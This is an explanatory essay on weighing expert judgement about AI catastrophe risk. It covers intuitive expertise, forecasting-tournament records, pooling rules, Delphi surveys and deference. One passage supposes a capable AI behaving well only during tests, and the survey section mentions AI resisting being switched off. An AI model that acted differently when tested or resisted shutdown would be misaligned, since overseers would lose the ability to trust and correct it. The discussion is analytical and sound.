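Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests come back positive. When researchers asked some of them how, they could not at first say. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how interviewers worked out which signs the nurses had noticed by going back through particular cases with them. The medical literature did not yet mention some of these signs, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor would have been wrong to ignore the nurses until they could explain their judgements.

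As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure when he assessed new candidates.

### Regularity and feedback

Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts like the nurses, and Kahneman had spent much of his studying mistakes like his own. They expected to disagree about intuition, and after several years of working together found that they mostly didn't. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation calls up an answer from memory. For this to work, two conditions must hold:

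- **Regularity.** The environment must contain cues that reliably go with what happens next.
- **Feedback.** The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear results.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets pay off over time. Kahneman and Klein contrast this with the prices of individual stocks and long-term political events, where there is almost nothing to learn. They also warn that feedback can mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor had frequent hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He was often right because he was spreading the disease himself by examining patients' tongues without washing his hands in between.

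The expert's confidence is not a useful substitute for these conditions. People feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is poor, and flimsy, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. This is a particular danger in a small field, where a researcher who has heard one argument about superintelligence from ten colleagues may feel that she has ten reasons to believe it.

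Many professionals are also skilled at one part of their job but not another. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. So a reader should ask whether an expert has had the chance to learn the kind of judgement she is making, which may be only a small part of what she is known for.

### Capabilities, research ideas and extinction

Short-range forecasts of AI capabilities meet both conditions reasonably well. Scores on many tests have risen fairly steadily for years, and new models appear every few months, so a forecaster soon finds out whether she was right. But she gets fewer independent lessons than it seems, since one better model can raise the scores on twenty tests at once. Forecasters get hardly any feedback on predictions ten years ahead.

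Judgements of research ideas are more mixed. A researcher who works with present models can find out within days or weeks whether an experiment came out as she expected, and she may do this hundreds of times over her career. So if she has a bad feeling about a proposed experiment, her colleagues should take it seriously even if she can't explain it. Judging how important an idea will prove is much harder. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Seven years later, two of the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, found no correlation between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and how often the papers were later cited.

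A further problem for alignment researchers is that they can experiment only on current models. If a more capable system learned to behave well only during tests, its good results would be misleading feedback, like the doctor's, and could make researchers trust a method more as it became less safe.

Estimates of the probability of extinction meet neither condition. AI has never caused an extinction, so nobody can have learned which signs come before one. The probability also depends on what governments and companies do over several decades, and Kahneman and Klein consider that kind of thing close to impossible to forecast. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated specialists were no better at long-term predictions than untrained newspaper readers.

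This counts against optimistic intuitions as much as pessimistic ones. LeCun's decades of work on neural networks have not trained him to recognise a safe path to superintelligence, and Yampolskiy's work has not trained him to recognise a fatal one. Either man's arguments could still be right, because a person can reason correctly about something that has never happened. But the reader has to judge those arguments, and the expert's feel for the subject adds little.

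Most experts' credences in extinction combine all of these judgements, and a reader can trust some parts more than others. Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, is largely a forecast of capabilities. Nobody has had practice judging his fifth, that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity.

### When a simple formula does better

Even experienced people tend to predict less accurately than simple formulas when an environment is only slightly regular. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as success at college or reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but were more accurate in almost every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons.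 The formula did better in 63 and the experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65.

Lewis Goldberg found part of the explanation in 1970. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements to estimate how much weight they gave each of the test's 11 scales. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only the clinician's own weights, but unlike a person, it always gave the same answer to the same test results. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the weights hardly matter. Formulas with equal weights, or even random weights in the right direction, generally beat the experts too.

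It would be convenient to have such a formula for AI risk, but Kahneman and Klein list what it would need:

- a list of the factors that matter, which people can be confident is adequate
- an outcome that someone can measure reliably
- a collection of similar cases
- enough at stake to justify the effort
- conditions that will not soon change and make the formula obsolete

AI risk clearly meets the condition that enough is at stake, but it doesn't meet the other conditions. Using Dawes's equal weights would remove the need to estimate weights from past catastrophes, but someone would still have to know whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could not agree on whether very fast economic growth would be good or bad news.

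Goldberg's method might still be of some use, because it needs only the expert's own judgements. An expert could give her probability of catastrophe in a hundred imagined futures that differ in, say, the speed of progress, the quality of monitoring and the number of competing labs. A formula fitted to her answers would give estimates that don't vary with her mood, whereas Carlsmith said his mood could shift his estimate between 1% and 10%. But the formula would reproduce her mistakes along with her insights. Goldberg could compare his formulas with the patients' actual diagnoses, but there are no known outcomes to compare this one with.

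### What the tournament showed about AI progress

An expert who can't explain a judgement may still have a good record. The best comparison of records comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI, climate technology and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

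On AI, both groups expected much less progress than there was. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
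| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were wrong about AI too, but less so. If the four outcomes were independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of about 65, the product of the four ratios between the columns. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so they were far from independent, and the real ratio is probably closer to the 2 to 4 that each question gives alone.

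Even that may overstate what the AI experts knew. Climate experts also expected more progress in their field than the superforecasters did, and they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So perhaps experts simply tend to expect a lot of progress in their own fields, and in AI that turned out to be right.

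Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is another case of a formula matching the experts, but it does not extend to extinction, because a rule that predicts no change would have a perfect record on human survival until the year humanity died out.

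More recent forecasts have not obviously caught up with AI progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its newer panel, LEAP, how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert takes. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

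### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the panel (LEAP), surveyed in August and September 2025, saw a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by the end of 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* report (2025) also gives the panel's forecasts for earlier dates. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, gives his own figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

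| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of the experts | not given | 10% to 50% | 30% to 81% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

AI solved or helped to solve two of the problems within about fifteen months of the survey. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Kakaes writes in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column, that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found a case in which the equations break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) calls it only the second Millennium problem to be solved, and reports that OpenAI denied rumours about the proof's origins. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most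 famous problem* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

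The median forecast of 60% meant that the event was more likely than not, so its early arrival does not make the forecast wrong. The timing was surprising, but it is hard to tell from the numbers alone how surprising. Under LEAP's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven years to accept the one earlier solution. The question for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland gave 2% because he had read these rules. Someone who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics might also have given 2%, and both forecasts will get the same excellent Brier score.

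In their written reasons, many panellists who gave low forecasts cited the waiting period, which was a sound reason. Others argued that present methods could not produce deep new ideas. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". A reader can now see that the second reason was wrong, which nobody could have learned from the score.

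The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was an unexplained expert judgement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year and a half. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Some of the more sceptical panellists dismissed such corporate statements, and one cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems.

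Hassabis was much nearer the truth, although a rival company got there first and it took about twenty months. He had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but he also knew what his company's unpublished systems could do and saw new results all the time. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, he was in a better position to judge than someone who knew the problems well but not the systems. But one success is weak evidence, and it would not make him a good judge of whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

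### From short-term accuracy to long-term risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. If the participants who forecast AI progress well had tended to agree about extinction, readers would have some reason to listen to them.

Short-term forecasting skill may still help in judging long-term risk, but nobody can test that yet. For now, the question makes little practical difference, because a reader who thought the skill carried over completely, and listened only to the most accurate quarter of participants, would still find much the same range of views. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance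 and the experts 9%.

Forecasters' track record on AI progress can still affect an estimate of risk indirectly, if the risk depends on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median answer of 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Suppose a reader accepts both figures, ignores intermediate rates of progress, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress persuade her to raise the chance of rapid progress to 70%, her estimate rises to 7.6%.

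So being wrong about the mathematical olympiad can reasonably double someone's estimate of the risk. But the 2% and the 10% are judgements about a catastrophe nobody has seen, and no benchmark score will show whether they are right.

### Familiarity with safety research

A reader who can't use records might instead trust the people who know most about the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics, about how well they knew some ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share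 who had heard of it at all.)

People who knew AI safety concepts better tended to be more worried about AI. The more familiar they were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

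Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. This is plausible, since someone who has never thought about why an AI might resist being switched off may well change their mind after hearing the argument. If Field is right, the worried experts have seen arguments that some sceptics haven't, and a reader should give the worried experts' judgement more weight.

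The correlation between knowing about AI risk and worrying about it could equally come from self-selection. People who already find AI frightening are more likely to read about its dangers and learn the vocabulary, while people who find the idea silly soon stop reading. Similarly, theologians know more about theology than most atheists do, but this is not much evidence that God exists.

The correlation is also small, and a few people could account for most of it. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, while academics averaged 3.3. If the safety researchers also knew the term better than everyone else by about 1.5 standard deviations, which seems likely for people who work on the subject, they alone would produce a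 correlation of around −0.18. Only about 10% of the people Field wrote to replied, so those who did may not be typical.

A better test would be to teach the ideas to people chosen at random. Field ran a small version of this test by having each participant read one of four short passages, one of which did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance. This is mild evidence against the first interpretation, although people can't learn much from a few minutes with one passage.

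The advice to trust those who know more is ambiguous about which knowledge matters. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts such as Markov random fields. Readers will trust the safety researchers if they think extinction depends mainly on how superintelligent agents would behave, and the engineers if they think it depends on how real systems work. They therefore already need a view about the subject to choose whom to trust.

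### The case against using the probabilities in policy

Trusting the wrong expert matters more when governments do it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no current estimate of extinction risk is good enough to justify restricting people's freedom. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by past frequencies, by a reliable theory, or by a record of good judgement.
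2. There are no useful past frequencies, because extinction through AI is too unlike anything in a possible reference class.
3. There is no reliable theory of technological progress and government from which to calculate the risk.
4. There is no relevant record. Skill at other forecasts may not carry over, scoring cannot detect people who exaggerate very small risks, and nobody will score forecasts of extinction.
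5. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that does not depend on controversial beliefs which reasonable people can reject.
6. So governments should not base such limits on these probabilities.

The fifth premise makes this an argument about policy. A private investor can act on a hunch, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies or academics using these forecasts. But a government that banned the open release of powerful AI models would burden particular people, and could not justify the ban to them by saying only that an expert had a bad feeling. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", and point out that participants in the 2022 tournament mostly explained their estimates with the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

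Narayanan and Kapoor also think the numbers confuse the officials who use them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for someone whose P(doom) was about a thousand times lower.

The second, third and fourth premises are largely right. Kahneman and Klein's conditions support them, as does the lack of any link between accuracy and risk estimates in the tournament. Some of the argument's supporting claims are weaker. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor said that anyone who did use the figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters tend to outperform specialists. The results published a year later showed that the two groups did equally well overall and that the specialists did better on AI.

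They also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Under a logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster will lean towards the high end of her range. But this need not be an exaggeration. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 3.4%, which is far above the middle value of 0.1%. She should also bet at 3.4%, because one of the three possible risks is much higher than the others.

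Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that worried people are the most likely to join the AI safety community. They accept that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict others bears the burden of proof.

### Three replies

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has replied that inaction also rests on a guess. Suppose a law would cost $100 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On expected costs alone, the law is worth passing if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has written down a number.

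Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the two choices are not equivalent, since a government needs a reason to interfere with people but not to leave them alone. Many people share this view, but it is a claim about political legitimacy, not evidence. It is also less persuasive when the people who would bear the risk are not the ones taking it. A citizen who never agreed to let a company build a superintelligence might say that the government also owes her a justification for not intervening.

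Molly Hickman replied, for the forecasting site Metaculus, that numerical forecasts make people accountable. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI winning an olympiad gold medal. Without that number, they could have said afterwards that they had always thought it possible. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about forecasts of this kind, and Narayanan co-wrote the LEAP report. They recommend forecasting the performance and economic effects of AI systems, as long as the question measures something that matters. But nobody will ever be held accountable in this way for a probability of extinction.

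A third objection, from a reader commenting on the essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim about restricting AI development, which is that it is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asked why policies should not also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high.

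This seems to be the most damaging of the replies, because it accepts most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the numbers. Some policies, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, are cheap and would be useful whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%. But a long pause in AI development would be a costly mistake at 0.01% and might be far too little at 50%, and refusing to pause has the opposite problem. Officials deciding on a pause have no option that is right in both cases, so they need some view about which case is more likely, even if the only people who can offer one are experts whose judgement nobody has been able to test.

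## Combining expert estimates with one's own reasoning

A reader who can't check an expert's judgement can still treat it as evidence. Suppose she puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then hears a specialist give a high estimate. She thinks specialists like him would give a high estimate in 60% of the worlds where the catastrophe is coming and in 20% of the worlds where it is not. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying her odds by 3 gives 3 to 19, which raises her credence to about 14%.

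Whether the specialist said 40% or 90%, she stops at 14% because she thinks people like him often worry when there is no danger. If he had campaigned on the subject all his life and would give a high estimate in any world, she would learn nothing from hearing it. A high estimate from someone she had expected to dismiss the idea would move her much further. If such a person would give a high estimate in 20% of the catastrophe worlds and 2% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 10 and she should move to 34%.

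She also has to lower her probability when a specialist gives a low estimate, because a reader who updates only on worried experts will end up worried whatever the truth is. On her own figures, specialists give low estimates in 40% of the worlds where catastrophe happens and 80% of the worlds where it doesn't, so a low estimate should halve her odds and lower her probability to 2.6%.

The 60% and the 20% express the reader's judgement of how well experts' worries track real danger, since nobody has a sample of worlds from which to estimate them. The calculation makes that judgement explicit but doesn't replace it. Another reader might choose 60% and 50%, and would then raise her estimate only from 5% to 6%.

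### Counting the same evidence twice

Now a second specialist also gives a high estimate. If he reached it independently, the reader can multiply by 3 again, which gives odds of 9 to 19, or 32%. If he is only repeating the first specialist's view, he would have said the same thing whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 14%. With ten specialists, nine of whom defer to the first, she should still be at 14%, but if she counts all ten as independent, she will be more than 99.9% sure of catastrophe.

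Most experts form their estimates partly by copying others and partly on their own. Suppose there is an even chance that the second specialist copies the first, and that he otherwise judges for himself. If the first gives a high estimate, the second will also give one in 80% of the worlds where catastrophe happens and 60% of the others. The likelihood ratio is only 4/3, so his agreement raises the reader's probability of catastrophe from 14% to just 17%. But if he gives a low estimate, he can't have been copying, so his estimate counts in full and lowers her probability from 14% to 7%. In a close-knit field, an expert who disagrees can therefore tell a reader more than one who agrees.

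Economists call the group version of this problem an information cascade. Suppose researchers take turns announcing whether they think a safety method works. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and at the start both answers are equally likely. If the first two say that the method fails, the third should agree even if her own evidence is favourable, because it is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a hundred identical verdicts may reflect only two people's evidence. The group will settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, even though everyone has reasoned well. If all hundred had announced only what their own evidence suggested, the majority would almost never be wrong.

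In a 2023 talk on AI risk, Katja Grace of AI Impacts advised her audience to come up with their own guess before mixing it with everyone else's, or at least to do the two separately. One of her reasons was that a community can easily fall into a cascade.

*Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two online forums that discuss AI risk said whose views on the arrival of advanced AI they deferred to most, second most and third most. They named themselves and the researcher Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else, followed by Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The write-up groups Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. A newcomer who asked five forum users when advanced AI would arrive might therefore have heard much the same reasoning several times. The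 respondents were volunteers, and some may have been embarrassed to admit that they had no view of their own, so actual deference could be greater.

### Deferring to Yudkowsky without saying so

In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked at Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, gives an example from his own career. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he explained how it might help researchers understand possible agents and eventually set an AI's values. He now wishes he had answered that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky did, because it seemed interesting and because he knew mathematics. The longer explanation was also true, but a listener would have counted him as a second person who had worked out for himself that decision theory mattered.

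Benson-Tilsen thinks that enough people deferred to others to distort the whole field, which put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence. He accepts that people will defer, since nobody can become an expert on every important question, but he asks them to say when they are doing it. Others would then hear "Yudkowsky thinks X" instead of "everyone thinks X", and could take their criticism to Yudkowsky.

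Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI strategy for many years, objected that people working full time on the subject should not have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. Dai listed judgements of Yudkowsky's that had seemed to him obvious mistakes at the time, including the hope that a small team could win a race to build safe AI and a failure to worry enough that announcing this aim would inspire competitors. Benson-Tilsen replied that he too thought the deference had been harmful, and that he did not hold the position Dai was attacking. Dai later accepted that he had partly misunderstood, but still thought this was a strange example of unavoidable deference, because the people concerned could have studied the question themselves.

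Benson-Tilsen's remedy helps prevent double counting, but a listener may still give Yudkowsky's single opinion too much weight, which is closer to Dai's concern. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a strategy, and that people had trusted his choice of strategy because he explained the background well. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky's record of dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at least cancels the extra weight he gets for having thought about the subject so long.

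### Who stays to argue

Experts can also agree without copying each other, because people who disagreed have left the field. Suppose a thousand capable people look into AI risk, and only those convinced by the arguments make a career of studying it. If the danger is real, 100 of them do, and if it is not, 50 do. The specialists will be almost unanimous in both cases, so their unanimity is not evidence of whether the danger is real. The share who stayed would be some evidence, but nobody keeps count of the people who looked into the risk and left.

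The forecaster Nuño Sempere put the risk at around 10% but distrusted very high estimates. One of his main reasons, he wrote in 2023, was that a small and intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for the danger, while no community had put the same effort into arguments against it. One of his forecasting colleagues added that a person who thinks the risk is one in a million will seldom spend years refining the case for that view. Specialists would probably have good replies to the reasons such people gave on the spot, but the same people might have made a much better case if they had worked on it for years.

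Sempere had also heard advocates say that newcomers each reject the argument for a different reason, and that advocates can persuade them only one at a time. He thought this would make the argument look stronger than it is. If twenty people each raise one objection and each lose a separate debate, nobody has assessed how strong the twenty objections are together.

A commenter replied that the arguments are public and the field is no longer young. Even if advocates put in ten times the effort, the imbalance matters much less after a thousand arguments than after ten, and readers can examine the arguments themselves. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody has thought of some decisive objection. It is less reassuring about questions of degree, such as whether Carlsmith's third premise deserves 40% or 15%, because the people who would have said 15% are the ones most likely to have left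 the field.

### Averaging 0.12% and 20%

A reader who knows which estimates are separate still needs a way to combine them. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration finished with medians of 0.12% and 20%. She could average the two, which gives about 10%, or take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, so she multiplies 832 by 4 and takes the square root, which gives odds of about 1 to 58, or 1.7%.

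*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each common pooling rule gives the right probability. The table applies these results to the two groups.

| Rule | Result | A case in which it is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10% | One group has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that group |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | Both groups started at 50%, have independent evidence, and overstate its strength in the same way |
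| Multiply the odds, then divide by the shared starting odds | depends on the start | Both groups had the same starting credence and have independent evidence |

Averaging probabilities makes sense when a question has two possible readings. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to have meant either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging in the same way when you have no idea which of two experts to trust.

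In the case where the geometric mean is exactly right, both groups are overconfident and report the square of the odds that their evidence justifies. The sceptics' evidence would then justify odds of 1 to 29, or about 3%, and the concerned group's evidence would justify 1 to 2, or 33%. If both groups had started at 50%, combining these odds would give 1 to 58. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two groups fit this case.

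The third rule's answer depends heavily on where the two groups started. If both began at 5%, it gives 0.6%. If both began at 0.12%, the sceptics have learned nothing since and only the concerned group has evidence to add, so the answer is 20%. If both began at 20%, the answer is 0.12%. The same rule took the reader from 5% to 32% after she heard two independent specialists, each of whom alone would have moved her to 14%. Either kind of mean would have left her at 14%, which is correct only if the second specialist adds no new information.

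Very low estimates also affect the geometric mean much more than the ordinary average, as Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out. If the sceptics had said one in a billion instead of 0.12%, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to less than 0.002%. Whether this is desirable depends on how credible the low estimate is. One critic of the geometric mean imagined two surveyors inspecting a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it will collapse tonight at 50%, and the other at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean is about one in three million, even though the first surveyor's estimate is reason enough not to sleep there.

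In forecasting tournaments, where the answers eventually became known, averaging on the odds scale and then moving the result further from 50% has improved scores. AI risk has no such answers yet, so a reader can choose between the rules only by asking why the groups disagree, which the 2023 project did not settle. The two groups get equal weight only because the organisers recruited 11 people for each. If they had recruited 20 sceptics and 2 concerned participants, each with their group's median estimate, the average over everyone would have been 2%.

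The choice of rule matters for decisions. Tammet and colleagues prove that averaging, the geometric mean and simple multiplication of the odds always agree on whether an event is more likely than not. All three imply that catastrophe probably won't happen, which is of little use to a government. A government that would act on a 5% risk would act if it used the average but not if it used the geometric mean.

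### Asking experts in rounds

Organisers can also let experts revise their estimates under controlled conditions, instead of applying a formula to finished ones. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity is supposed to stop them from following whoever is most senior. In an early experiment at the RAND Corporation, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the end, the highest answer was only two or three times the lowest, but nobody ever found out whether the experts had converged on the right number.

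The largest recent example for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers, other experts' comments, and summaries of those comments. In all, 214 experts (79%) completed every round.

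On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

"Catastrophic" here covers harms far milder than extinction, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified by cost alone. These figures therefore can't be compared with the 20% and 0.12%. They are also averages over experts, and a few high answers can raise an average a lot. If nine experts say 3% and one says 90%, the average is nearly 12%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so many of them may have given estimates well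 below 10% for risks whose average was above 10%.

The experts were not a random sample either. Some had nominated themselves, and each rated only risks in their own areas, which they may be especially worried about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and explain that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states more bluntly in a heading that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, although the sentence below it attributes this to the experts.

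Delphi also makes double counting harder to avoid. By the third round, the experts had twice seen what the others thought, and their survey forms came pre-filled with their own earlier answers. The final figures are therefore partly all-things-considered credences. The first round is a better guide to how many experts reached a conclusion separately.

Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method exposes disagreements on questions with no historical record but doesn't resolve them, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better. The 2023 collaboration on AI risk makes that doubtful, at least on the question of extinction.

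### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, described in a 1991 book, that gives experts unequal weights. Each expert answers the real question and a set of test questions from the same field. The organisers already know the answers to the test questions or will soon learn them. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If she is well calibrated, then across 20 test questions about one true value should fall below her range, one above it, nine between the bottom of the range and her median, and nine between her median and the top.

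| | Below the range | In the lower half | In the upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't get a high weight by giving very wide ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight. If the first two experts in the table had equally narrow ranges, the first would get about 90% of the weight and the second 10%.

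Volcanologists have used the method to advise the authorities on Montserrat, where an eruption began in 1995. They could test one another on how volcanoes behave. For AI risk, the nearest available test questions are about the progress of AI systems. In the 2022 tournament, these would probably have given the AI experts more weight than the superforecasters, but accuracy on such questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. The choice of test questions could largely determine the combined estimate, which would be 18% if the concerned group received 90% of the weight and 2% if the sceptics did.

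### How far to defer

The philosopher David Christensen imagined two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill evenly and calculate different shares, $43 and $45. He argued that each should become much less confident, because an answer isn't more likely to be right just because it's yours. In 2017 Gregory Lewis, the doctor who recommends stating resilience, defended a strong form of this view, called epistemic modesty. He argued that on most questions people should give very little weight to the view they personally find most persuasive and should follow an idealised consensus of experts.

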